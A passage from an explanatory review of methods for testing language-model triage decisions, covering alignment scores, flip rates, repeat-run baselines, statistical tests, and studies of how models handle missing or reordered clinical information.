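A high score means that a system decides like the people it was compared with, not that those people were right. A system that copied a medic who treats every missing reading as normal could score 1 while under-triaging the same patients as the medic. DARPA intended the score to predict trust, and the evidence that it does is positive but modest. McVay and colleagues found correlations of 0.22 and 0.23 between alignment and trust, so alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings.

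*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, by Brian Hu and colleagues, uses a simpler measure. Their dataset has 62 scenarios, each written to bring out one of six attributes:

| Attribute | A decision-maker high in it tends to | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the rules even when an exception seems sensible | 3 |
| Fairness | Ignore rank, group and past behaviour | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefer a narrower range of outcomes | 8 |
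| Continuing care | Stay with the current patient | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favour patients who behaved well | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Do the most good for the whole group | 21 |

Each answer is labeled high or low, and the correct answer is the one whose label matches the target. In one scenario, six soldiers arrive at a field hospital. The medic can treat all six together with an inexperienced colleague, giving each a moderate chance, or treat three personally and leave three to the colleague. Dividing the soldiers is labeled high risk aversion, so it is correct only if the target is high.

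The scenario's author assigned the labels, and at least one other researcher reviewed them. Hu and colleagues designed the labels to be obvious, but this one takes some arithmetic. If a moderate chance is 50% and the divided soldiers have chances of 90% and 10%, both plans save three people on average. The number saved varies less under the divided plan, with a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 1.2. A medic could still reasonably think that leaving three soldiers with a 10% chance is the riskier choice.

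The accuracy for an attribute is the share of answers whose label matches the target, and overall accuracy is the average over the six attributes. Each of the three protocol scenarios therefore counts seven times as much as each of the 21 utilitarian ones. Without instructions, Llama 2 13B, the best model tested, matched high targets 49% of the time and low targets 51% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80% and 76% when its instructions described the target attribute, and to 83% and 86% when the researchers also collected five answers under instructions for the target and five under instructions for its opposite, and counted the second five as negative votes. All the scenarios were complete, so the results don't show whether the instructions would still work when a description has gaps.

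### Comparing attributes before and after

A tester could find out by measuring a system's attributes on complete scenarios and then on altered versions of them. A poster by Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, includes a scenario that shows the kind of difference to watch for. Patient A, who has the worse wound, set off the bomb that injured Patient B. An ordinary system treats A first, but one told to give weight to moral responsibility treats B first.

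If the tester deletes the fact that A set off the bomb, the second system should switch to A, even though its attitude to blame may be the same, because the description no longer contains anyone to blame. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), which concerns similar methods outside triage, excludes a question from the score if every answer is equally close to the target, and a tester could exclude this version for the same reason. Deleting the severity of A's wound is a better test because the description still includes the fact that A set off the bomb, so a system that still follows its target should choose B.

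The score also has to reflect changes in the system's choices. Adams and colleagues give each choice a value for the attribute and average the values of the system's choices. The score is 1 minus the gap between that average and the target. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 and the target is 0.5. A system that always makes choices worth 0.5 scores 1. If missing information makes it pick choices worth 0 half the time and choices worth 1 the other half, the average and the score stay the same.

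Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, keep the whole distribution of choices and compare two distributions by their Jensen-Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q with midpoint M = ½(P + Q), it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Suppose a system favours the less blameworthy patient in 80% of complete scenarios and 50% of ablated ones. The divergence is about 0.07. That sounds small, although the system has gone from a clear preference to none, so a tester should report the percentages as well.

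A before-and-after test could then run like this:

1. Put a set of complete probes to the system and record its distribution of choices.
2. Alter the medical information in the same probes, leave the facts that the attribute depends on, and record the distribution again.
3. Repeat the complete probes, to see how far the distribution moves with no alteration.
4. Put the altered probes to the trusted medics.
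5. Put both versions to a simple program that follows a fixed rule, such as always treating the less blameworthy patient.

The test includes medics because people may also decide differently when they know less. Cohn and colleagues distinguish a stable attribute from the behaviour it produces, giving the example of someone who wants to save as many lives as possible but turns to the most critical patients once enough others are safe. If the medics' decisions shift in the same direction as the system's and by as much, the system has arguably kept its alignment. DARPA suggested the fixed-rule program as a general check on alignment scores. If the program's measured attribute changes between the two versions of the scenario, the alteration has damaged the probes, because the program's rule can't have changed.

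The test would need many more probes than researchers have usually had. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes for each decision-maker in each scenario. In a trial with 32 medical participants, they had about 12 probes per attribute, and alignment did not significantly predict trust. The Hu dataset has fewer than 30 scenarios for each attribute.

None of the ITM results from Hu, Adams, Cohn, McVay and their colleagues include this kind of comparison. DARPA's evaluators may have run one without publishing it, and another group may have published one outside the programme.

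## How is sensitivity measured?

Once a tester has reference decisions, they can measure how much an alteration affects a system in several ways, which can give different results. In the formulas below, N is the number of scenarios, dᵢ is the system's decision on scenario i as written, and d′ᵢ is its decision on the altered version. The reference decisions for the two versions are rᵢ and r′ᵢ. 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

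### Flips and the repeat-run baseline

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of scenarios in which the decision changes:

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[d′ᵢ ≠ dᵢ]

It needs no reference decision, so a tester can calculate it for thousands of fuzzed scenarios. But a language model may also change its answer when nothing in the scenario has changed. To allow for this, the tester runs the original again, gets a second decision d*ᵢ, and subtracts:

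repeat-run baseline = (1/N) Σ 1[d*ᵢ ≠ dᵢ]

excess = flip rate − repeat-run baseline

Suppose a system changes 14 of 100 decisions when the breathing rate is deleted and 6 of 100 when it gets the same text twice. The first rate is 8 percentage points higher than the second.

Those 8 points look like 8 decisions that the deletion changed, but that is only right if the deletion reverses the answer every time in the scenarios it affects. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, worked out the general relation for a decision with two possible answers. If the system chooses yellow with probability p before the alteration and p′ after it, then

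expected flip rate = ½ [2p(1 − p) + 2p′(1 − p′)] + (p′ − p)²

The part in square brackets is the sum of the repeat-run baselines for the two versions. The effect of the alteration appears only as a squared term, so a small effect barely raises the flip rate. Suppose a system tags a red casualty yellow in 10% of runs before an alteration and 20% after it. Under-triage has doubled, but the expected flip rate is 26%, only one percentage point above the average baseline of 25%.

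Measuring the baseline on the original alone can be worse. If the system tags the casualty yellow in 80% of runs before and 90% after, the original's baseline is 32% and the expected flip rate is still 26%. The flip rate is then below the baseline even though the alteration does harm. A flip rate near the baseline is therefore weak evidence that an alteration has no effect.

### How often models change their answers to the same text

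Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented cases ten times each through a clinical agent, a language model that makes a series of decisions about a patient. Across six yes-or-no decisions, 8.7% of pairs of runs of the same case disagreed. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. The overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models, so a tester can't use a baseline measured on a different model or decision.

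How much a model's answers vary between identical runs also depends on the settings. With the temperature, which controls the randomness of answers, set to zero, three of the four models run on the researchers' own machines gave the same answers in all five runs. A model hosted by a vendor was also tested this way, and its answers still varied. Taking the majority of five answers reduced the main model's baseline variation by 39%.

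Triage answers used to vary a great deal between runs of the same prompt. In September 2023, Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of 391 casualties (*Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, 2024). They used nine sets of instructions and ran each combination of description and instructions ten times. GPT-4 chose the same START colour all ten times in 49.3% of combinations.

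More recent models seem more consistent. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, ran 50 telephone triage scenarios ten times each. GPT-5.2 changed its answer at least once in 20% of them, or 26% when it could search the web. The researchers' own system, ALLMTS, changed its answer in 6%. In that system, the model only answers questions from a nurses' guideline, and a fixed rule turns those answers into an urgency level. The scale and the cases differ from those in the START test, so the comparison with GPT-4 is only rough.

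Two studies of consumer questions counted only major changes in triage advice between two runs. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used 150 respiratory questions, and *Large language models for late-life depression* used 30 pairs of answers for each model. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) ran 40 emergency cases through GPT-5.2 20 times each and measured how often the model gave its most common ESI level for each case.

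| Source | System | Runs | What counts as a change | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franc and colleagues | GPT-4 | 10 | Any difference among the ten | 51% |
| Janiszewski and colleagues | GPT-5.2 alone | 10 | Any difference among the ten | 20% |
| Janiszewski and colleagues | ALLMTS | 10 | Any difference among the ten | 6% |
| Heerschap and colleagues | GPT-5.2 with instructions | 20 | A run that differs from the most common answer | 15% |
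| *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 | 2 | Major triage inconsistency | 1.3%, 3.3%, 5.3% |
| *Large language models for late-life depression* | ChatGPT, Gemini, Doubao | 2 | Major triage inconsistency | 3.3%, 6.7%, 13.3% |

These rates depend heavily on how a change is defined. If a system gives a different answer in one run out of ten on average, two runs will disagree 18% of the time, but ten runs will include at least one disagreement 65% of the time. A tester who compares one altered run with one original run needs the two-run rate as a baseline.

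Repeating a run also doesn't show how much a harmless change of wording matters. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), which tested how models use software tools, found that rewording requests changed scores about 58 times as much as rerunning them for one model and 11 times as much for another. Franc and colleagues attributed more of the variation to repetition than to the instructions, but GPT-4's accuracy still ranged from 47% to 72% depending on which instructions it received. Deleting a finding also changes the wording, so the tester needs the irrelevant-sentence control described earlier as well as repeated runs.

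### Direction, size and cost of errors

A flip can correct an error, cause one, or replace one wrong answer with another. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two models each flipped about 19.5% of their answers under the same type of alteration, but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other 8.

For triage, the direction of the errors matters too:

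change in under-triage = (1/N) Σ 1[d′ᵢ is less urgent than r′ᵢ] − (1/N) Σ 1[dᵢ is less urgent than rᵢ]

The change in over-triage uses the same formula, with "more urgent" in place of "less urgent". These measures avoid the problem with small effects. If a system's under-triage doubles from 10% to 20% of runs, the change is 10 percentage points, regardless of the flip rate.

Overall figures can hide harm if most patients were never at risk of under-triage. In the START test, GPT-4 under-triaged 3.1% of all cases but 19.1% of red cases. Only 35 of the 391 casualties were red, so they had little effect on the total. Testers should therefore also report the change for each acuity level.

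Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) also takes account of how far wrong a decision is. For a scale with K levels,

QWK = 1 − (Σ wₐᵦ Oₐᵦ) / (Σ wₐᵦ Eₐᵦ), with wₐᵦ = (a − b)² / (K − 1)²

where Oₐᵦ is the number of scenarios with reference level a and system level b, and Eₐᵦ is the number expected by chance, given how often each level occurs. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On the five-level ESI, an error of one level has a weight of 1/16 and an error of four levels has a weight of 1. The change in QWK is the score on the altered scenarios minus the score on the originals.

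QWK gives errors in both directions the same weight, so a system could switch from over-triage to under-triage with little change in its score. The harm-weighted cost distinguishes them:

cost = c₁ × (number under-triaged) + c₂ × (number over-triaged)

If the system that flipped 14 decisions was wrong on all of them, its total penalty depends on the direction of the flips. With the earlier penalties of 10 for under-triage and 1 for over-triage, 10 downward flips and 4 upward ones total 10 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 104, while 4 downward and 10 upward total 4 × 10 + 10 × 1 = 50. The flip rate and the accuracy are the same in both cases. Some of these errors would have happened on a rerun with the scenarios unchanged, so a fair test compares the average penalty over several runs of each version.

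### The area under a degradation curve

When a tester removes information in steps, each step gives one point on the degradation curve. If Qⱼ is the decision quality when a share xⱼ of the information is missing, the average height of the curve is

area = Σ (xⱼ₊₁ − xⱼ)(Qⱼ + Qⱼ₊₁)/2 ÷ (largest x − smallest x)

Suppose a tester removes 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the findings. System A's accuracy is 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, and System B's is 90%, 90%, 90%, 40% and 30%. The normalized area under the accuracy curve is 70% for both systems, but B is better if reports usually lack a third of the findings, and A is better if they usually lack two thirds. The tester should publish the whole curve, or weight each point by how often that amount of information is missing in practice.

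The same approach works for flips. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) calculates a separate flip rate for each strength of alteration to compare two kinds of alteration at equal strength. Equal percentages don't guarantee equal strength, because deleting 20% of a report's sentences may do much more damage than misspelling 20% of its words.

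### Confidence and deferral

An alteration can make a system less sure of a decision without changing it. If cᵢ and c′ᵢ are the probabilities that the system gives for the same answer before and after, then

change in confidence = (1/N) Σ (c′ᵢ − cᵢ)

*Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), a test of how language models allocate medical care, shows that a large shift in probability can coincide with a low flip rate. The largest shift for any model and attribute occurred when DeepSeek V4 Flash received information about caregiving, but that information flipped only 19% of its decisions. The model's probability often started so far below 50% that even a large shift didn't raise it above 50%.

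A tester can also look at the probability p that a model gives to the correct level, even if the model doesn't state that level. Srirag and colleagues used the surprisal, −ln p, which rises as p falls. Over a triage conversation, the average surprisal rose by between 0.74 and 1.82 for four models, equivalent to p falling to between a half and a sixth of its starting value.

Evaluators should compare a system's stated confidence with its accuracy. If removing findings lowers confidence from 90% to 85% but lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%, the system's confidence has fallen far too little.

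For deferral, the measure is

change in deferral = (share deferred with the alteration) − (share deferred without it)

An increase in deferrals is usually good if a decisive finding is missing and bad if only the wording has changed. A system that defers every hard case will make fewer errors on the rest, so the tester should report the error rate and the deferral rate together. How the tester scores a missing answer also matters. ALLMTS gave no answer in 9 of 566 scenarios, and Janiszewski and colleagues counted all nine as under-triage.

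### Could the difference be chance?

Both versions of a scenario describe the same patient, so the tester should compare them in pairs. In the example with 14 flips under the alteration and 6 on reruns, the strength of the evidence depends on how many scenarios flipped in both. If all 6 scenarios that flipped on the rerun also flipped under the alteration, then 8 flipped only under the alteration and none flipped only on the rerun. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If no scenario flipped in both, the split is 14 to 6, and one that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

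This is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that differ. To test a change in accuracy, let b be the number of scenarios that the system got right before the alteration and wrong after it, and c the number that went the other way. Then

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a large value means that chance is an unlikely explanation. With small numbers, it is better to calculate the probability exactly, as in the example above. The test also works for direction. The split of 10 downward flips and 4 upward ones cost 104 instead of 50, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time if each flip were equally likely to go either way. The tester would need more scenarios before concluding that the alteration mainly causes under-triage.

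McNemar's test detects a shift in one direction, so it can't show that a system is stable. *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages* compared two runs on 150 messages with both McNemar's test and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. Kappa is necessary because a model could get 20 messages right only in the first run and another 20 right only in the second. McNemar's statistic would then be zero, although 40 answers had changed.

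Showing that an alteration has no important effect requires a different test. Before testing, the tester sets an equivalence margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and then checks that the whole range of plausible effects falls within it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses equivalence margins together with a baseline from repeated runs.

QWK has no simple pairwise test, so testers use the bootstrap. They draw N scenarios at random from the N they have, allowing repeats, recalculate the change in QWK, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. Srirag and colleagues did this 10,000 times to test whether agreement with the reference changed between the start and end of a conversation. With 425 conversations, the smaller Qwen model's QWK fell by 0.101, with an interval from 0.039 to 0.163.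 With 50 conversations written by clinicians, the change was −0.010, with an interval from −0.172 to +0.180. That interval includes −0.101, so a fall as large as the one in the larger set could have gone undetected in the smaller set.

Testing many alterations also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.25% here. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results the tester reports.

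Fuzzing makes this problem worse because it searches for failures. Suppose a system fails in 10% of runs on each of 1,000 variants, and none of the alterations has any effect. If the fuzzer runs each variant five times, about nine variants will fail at least three times by chance. The tester should rerun the variants that appear to fail and count only the new runs.

### Why variants of one scenario are not independent cases

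If a system misjudges asthma, it will probably misjudge most variants of the same asthma case. Suppose a tester writes m variants of each of n scenarios, and the results for two variants of the same scenario have a correlation of ρ. The nm results then carry about as much information as

effective number of cases = nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent cases. With 50 scenarios, 20 variants of each and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 results are worth about 95 cases. A flip rate of 14% would have a margin of error of about 7 points, not the 2 points that 1,000 independent cases would give. With the same correlation, the 64 responses behind ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate would be worth about eight.

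The bootstrap handles this correctly if the tester draws whole scenarios, each with all its variants and repeat runs. A mixed model is the other common method. For run j of scenario i, let P be the probability of under-triage and let x be 1 if the scenario is altered and 0 if not. Then

ln[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + uᵢ + (β₁ + vᵢ)x

Here β₁ is the typical effect of the alteration, uᵢ accounts for differences in difficulty between scenarios, and vᵢ accounts for the alteration doing more damage in some scenarios than in others. Neither method can make up for having very few scenarios.

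### Why low sensitivity is ambiguous

If deleting the breathing rate flips no decisions, the system may not use it, or another sign may be enough to produce the same decision, as the absent wrist pulse was in the earlier START example.

Stable answers can also be wrong. When Janiszewski and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 without the guideline, it was wrong on all ten runs for 12 of the 50 scenarios. Heerschap and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with a tool in which a statistical model chooses the ESI level. The statistical tool gave the same level in all 20 runs of every case. But on 10,030 hospital records, its accuracy was 42.8% and it under-triaged 29.8% of patients, while GPT-5.2's accuracy was 57.5% and it under-triaged 13.1%. The statistical tool reduces symptoms to yes-or-no indicators and treats any symptom missing from the notes as absent, so it may discard evidence that GPT-5.2 uses. Neither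 tool had the vital signs that the nurses saw when they set the reference level, so some of the disagreements with the nurses may not be errors.

Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, propose treating a lack of sensitivity as a warning sign. They studied language models as judges, which label or grade material in place of people. If a judge relies on the evidence, its performance should get worse as the evidence gets noisier. They gave GPT-5-mini 20 worked examples from each dataset, added increasing amounts of random error to the numbers, and repeated each level of noise five times. They then fitted a straight line,

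performance = β₀ + β₁ × noise + random error

and called a dataset sensitive if β₁ was significantly below zero. Only 49 of 138 classification datasets made up of tables passed. All four text datasets did, with typing errors and missing words as the noise.

They then tested the judge on clean data from 124 of the classification datasets. Its median accuracy was 61.8% on the insensitive datasets and 69.1% on the sensitive ones. This fits their suspicion that the judge was relying on weak cues or memorised answers where noise made no difference. But the 95% interval for the gap runs from −3.6 to +18.6 points, so there may be no real difference. Low accuracy could also cause the insensitivity, because a judge that is already close to guessing has little accuracy left to lose. They used one model and no triage data, so the result justifies investigating a stable triage system but not rejecting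 it.

With reference decisions, a tester can turn the directional and invariance checks described earlier into two rates that help to show whether a stable system is ignoring the evidence:

response rate = share of scenarios with r′ᵢ ≠ rᵢ in which d′ᵢ = r′ᵢ

false-flip rate = share of scenarios with r′ᵢ = rᵢ in which d′ᵢ ≠ dᵢ

A system that always tags casualties yellow has a false-flip rate of zero, but also a response rate of zero when the correct tag changes to red.

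## What happens when information is missing or contradictory?

A triage nurse starts with a sentence or two about why the patient has come and learns the rest by asking. If a system uses the added information, its decisions should improve as the conversation continues. Srirag and colleagues tested this with six language models, and no model's agreement with the correct ESI levels was clearly better at the end of a conversation than after the first four turns.

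The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and two sizes each of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Their instructions contained the ESI rules. They read 425 conversations of about 20 turns each, which software had written from hospital records. The patients were split almost evenly across the ESI levels. Two emergency clinicians wrote another 50 conversations (40 according to some of the paper's captions) as a check on the machine-written ones. The models also assigned a level to each of the 425 patients from the complete record.

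The table gives each model's agreement with the correct levels, measured by QWK.

| Model | Complete record | Simulated, first four turns | Simulated, whole conversation | Clinician-written, first four turns | Clinician-written, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.522 | 0.481 |
| Gemma 4, larger | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.639 | 0.629 |
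| Gemma 4, smaller | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.561 | 0.580 |
| Qwen 3.5, larger | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.562 | 0.544 |
| Qwen 3.5, smaller | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.624 | 0.614 |

In the simulated conversations, the two Qwen models got worse between the first four turns and the end by more than chance would explain. The other four models changed too little to tell whether the change was real. In the clinician-written conversations, chance could explain all six models' changes, but there were too few conversations to rule out a real improvement.

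### Complete records and complete conversations

Every model lost more agreement between the record and the simulated conversation than over the course of the conversation. Missing turns can't explain that loss, because it remained when the models had the whole conversation. The simulated conversations must have included most of the necessary facts, since three clinicians worked out the right triage levels almost perfectly from 50 of them, though the software might have left some facts out when it turned the records into dialogue.

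The models may be worse at reading a dialogue than a list of findings. Lee and colleagues found that layout can matter even when the facts are identical. Across four layouts of the same Korean hospital records, the F1 score (which combines missed and wrong assignments at each level) ranged from 0.499 to 0.569, compared with only 0.580 to 0.585 on American records. The dialogue format can't be the whole explanation, though, because all six models did better on the clinician-written conversations. The smaller Qwen scored 0.614 on those, about the same as its 0.604 on complete records, although the patients were different. Something about the machine-written dialogue may have made it harder for the models.

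The models also chose levels 2 and 3 too often. All six under-triaged level 1 patients at every stage, and they gave many of the least urgent patients a 2 or a 3. This limits their scores. On a set with equal numbers of patients at each level, a system that only chooses 2 or 3 can reach a QWK of at most 0.5, by giving a 2 to everyone at levels 1 and 2 and a 3 to everyone else. The highest score on the simulated conversations was 0.497, which the larger Gemma reached halfway through. A system like that can't respond properly to an alarming fact that appears late, because it rarely uses the level that the fact warrants. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-4o, which put fewer patients at level 1 than nurses did.

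Asking the models to reason for longer mostly made their results worse. Claude's agreement at the end of the simulated conversations fell from 0.346 to 0.289 when its reasoning mode was on. Srirag and colleagues also tried asking for a step-by-step plan and taking a majority vote over five answers, with similar results for most models. Lee and colleagues found that adding detailed guidelines for step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's QWK on American records from 0.562 to 0.386 and left it unchanged on Korean ones.

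Combining the models would not help much either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. At the end of the simulated conversations, the average QWK between pairs of models was 0.733, while the highest QWK between any model and the correct levels was 0.457.

### Choosing when to decide

In another experiment, the models could either choose a level at each checkpoint or wait for more of the conversation, but they had to choose at the end. Two doctors and a nurse did the same task on 50 of the simulated conversations, without seeing the correct levels or each other's answers.

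| Decision-maker | QWK at the moment of decision |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4, larger | 0.295 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.280 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.215 |
| Qwen 3.5, larger | 0.195 |
| Qwen 3.5, smaller | 0.016 |
| Gemma 4, smaller | 0.009 |
| Clinicians | 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943 |

The abstract gives the range of the clinicians' scores as 0.887 to 0.929, which leaves out the highest of the three scores in the results. Srirag and colleagues call the three clinicians experts, but they had worked in emergency departments for two years, one year, and three months, respectively.

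The clinicians could have scored above 0.88 and still made quite a few small errors, which would fit with experienced nurses often getting the ESI wrong. QWK penalizes small errors only lightly if patients are spread across the whole scale. On a balanced set, someone who gives the exact level to 60% of patients and misses by one level for the other 40% would score about 0.9. The models must have made many more errors than the clinicians, or much larger ones.

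The clinicians tended to wait for the later turns, while the models decided early. Across all 425 conversations, Claude had committed to a triage level by the halfway point in 68% of cases and the smaller Gemma in 89%. Waiting longer would not be enough to bring the models close to the clinicians, because they scored only 0.332 to 0.457 on the full set even when they had to read everything first.

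The near-zero scores of the two smallest models are odd because both scored above 0.32 at every fixed checkpoint on the full set. The 50 conversations may have been unusually hard for them, or the option to wait may have changed the levels they picked. Testing them at fixed checkpoints on the same 50 conversations would help separate the two explanations.

### Does the opening complaint anchor the decision?

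Srirag and colleagues conclude in their paper's title that the models "anchor on chief complaint", the patient's main reason for coming. Anchoring usually means giving too much weight to whatever comes first, as when a doctor hears "indigestion" and then discounts signs of a heart attack. But a complaint can also matter because of its content. Chest pain, for example, is important evidence wherever it appears in the conversation.

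The experiments with altered conversations can distinguish between these, as long as the models saw the same facts in each version. The table shows the change in QWK from the unaltered conversation. The first column of results is for the first checkpoint, and the others are for the end of the conversation.

| Model | Opening deleted, first checkpoint | Opening deleted, end | Opening moved to the end | Turns shuffled | Next quarter deleted |
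|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.069 | −0.019 | −0.018 | −0.025 | −0.013 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.026 | −0.022 | −0.003 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| Gemma 4, larger | −0.085 | −0.010 | +0.013 | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| Gemma 4, smaller | −0.206 | −0.089 | −0.034 | −0.016 | −0.009 |
| Qwen 3.5, larger | −0.126 | −0.040 | −0.020 | −0.016 | −0.002 |
| Qwen 3.5, smaller | −0.169 | −0.062 | −0.026 | +0.018 | +0.010 |

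Moving the opening four turns to the end meant the complaint no longer came first, but agreement stayed within 0.034 of the original for every model, and chance could explain all six differences. Shuffling the whole conversation made no clear difference either. These results count against anchoring in the usual sense, where a model gives the complaint extra weight because it comes first.

Srirag and colleagues instead conclude from the shuffling experiment that whatever comes first fixes the decision, because shuffling lowered agreement at the first checkpoint by between 0.092 and 0.253. But the model is given only four turns at that checkpoint, so shuffling also changes which facts it has. The effect disappeared once the model had all the turns. The models also received a fresh prompt at each checkpoint, without their previous answers, so an earlier decision could not have influenced a later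 one.

The models still depend somewhat on the complaint's content, though how much varies by model. Deleting the complaint from the start of the conversation, with the rest still visible, clearly hurt the performance of the smaller Gemma and both Qwen models. For Claude, GPT-5.5 and the larger Gemma, the loss was small enough to be due to chance. Deleting the next quarter of the conversation, which also contains about four turns, hurt GPT-5.5 as much as deleting the complaint.

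Later turns often reveal the complaint, which is probably why removing the opening had so little effect by the end. When Srirag and colleagues hid the opening and asked the models to write down the complaint, even the weakest model came fairly close. The same problem arose with the casualty whose fast breathing could substitute for her absent pulse as evidence.

Even at the first checkpoint, the six models scored between about 0.18 and 0.39 without the opening. A model with nothing to read would give every patient the same triage level and score zero, so the six must have been getting some information from other turns.

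Deleting later turns changed very little. Removing everything between the opening and the halfway point, about 40% of the conversation, changed no model's final QWK by more than 0.011. Of the 72 comparisons with later turns deleted, three showed a statistically significant fall at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce.

That doesn't prove that the models ignored those turns. QWK is an average over all the patients, so deleting or shuffling turns could improve some decisions and worsen others without changing it. Flip rates for individual patients, compared with a repeat-run baseline, would show whether the decisions were stable.

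### More evidence, more confidence in the wrong answer

Later turns did change the probabilities behind the decisions, but often in the wrong direction. The rise in surprisal described earlier means that the four open models assigned less probability to the correct level as simulated conversations went on.

A system that gave each of the five levels a 20% chance would have a surprisal of 1.61. In the simulated conversations, the four models were already worse than that at the first checkpoint, with averages between 2.22 and 8.45, and they ended between 2.96 and 10.27. Surprisal this high means that the models were often very sure of a wrong level. Since QWK hardly changed, they may have grown more confident in much the same wrong answers. In the clinician-written conversations, surprisal fell for the smaller Gemma and rose for the other three models.

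Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models can find the evidence but fail to combine it. When asked to list warning signs from the later turns, Claude and GPT-5.5 agreed on an average of 3.8 warning signs per simulated patient at level 1 and 1.8 at level 5, so these two could tell sicker patients from healthier ones when listing signs. This is decent evidence for the conclusion, but no clinician checked the lists, and listing signs with the categories supplied is easier than weighing them.

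Overconfidence of this kind makes missing information hard to notice. In *TRIAGE* (a different paper from the one by Kirch and colleagues), Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether intensive care patients would die in hospital. When gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, answered immediately, its confidence ranged from 50% to nearly 100%. When it reasoned first, its confidence never fell below 99.98% for any of 3,228 patients. In 72% of cases, its reasoning ended by stating its verdict, so the final answer only repeated it. A tester who deleted a vital measurement would see almost no fall in the model's confidence after reasoning.

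### Random gaps and missing evidence

Jang and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model to write separate reasons for expecting death and survival before giving a probability. They also tested the effect of missing measurements, using 1,000 patients from a dataset in which the average record has about 400 measurements from the first two days of intensive care.

For each patient, the researchers picked some of the sentences the model had written to support its prediction. They used another model, GPT-5.1, to find the measurements those sentences relied on, then erased those measurements from the record. As a control, they erased the same number of measurements at random. They then ran the model again and checked how well the new risk scores separated the patients originally predicted to survive from those predicted to die.

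Random erasure made almost no difference. Erasing the cited measurements did more damage as the share of sentences affected rose. Erasing the evidence for every sentence made agreement with the original predictions worse than chance. This makes sense, because the erasure removed the evidence for one outcome and left the evidence for the other. For example, a patient whom the model had expected to die now had a record of mostly reassuring findings.

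Random deletion alone would have made this model look robust, because with 400 measurements, a deleted reading usually has a similar one nearby. A casualty at a disaster scene may have only one breathing rate and one pulse reading, so random deletion would do more damage there. In both cases, the damage also depends on whether the gaps remove the evidence that matters. If sensors fail most often on the sickest patients, real gaps may resemble targeted erasure more than random deletion.

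When information was removed, the model mostly stopped citing it rather than making up values to fill the gaps. The researchers erased the evidence for half the sentences in the model's original reasons, then had it write new reasons. GPT-5.1 rated how far each original sentence survived, from 1 (retained) to 5 (absent). Sentences whose evidence had been erased averaged 4.63, while the others averaged 1.86.

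This model predicts death rather than an acuity level, and the two don't always match. A patient whose airway needs immediate treatment belongs at ESI level 1 even if she is very likely to survive.

### Missing and contradicted military reports

*WARBENCH*, a military test by Li and colleagues, shows how one strong model performed as more information was lost. Its 136 scenarios are based on conflicts since 1945. The nine models tested were GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest of the Qwen 3.5 models tested, Llama 4 Maverick and three small models (Phi-3 Mini, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B). Each wrote a plan, which earned up to 10 points for its choice of targets, use of resources, timing and protection of its own forces. The score is the total divided by 10.

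As well as deleting sentences at rising rates, the testers contradicted information at the same rates. Claude, which scored highest on the complete scenarios, fell slowly at first and then quickly as sentences disappeared:

| Sentences missing | Claude's score | Change from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.84 | |
| 20% | 0.82 | −0.02 |
| 40% | 0.74 | −0.08 |
| 60% | 0.52 | −0.22 |

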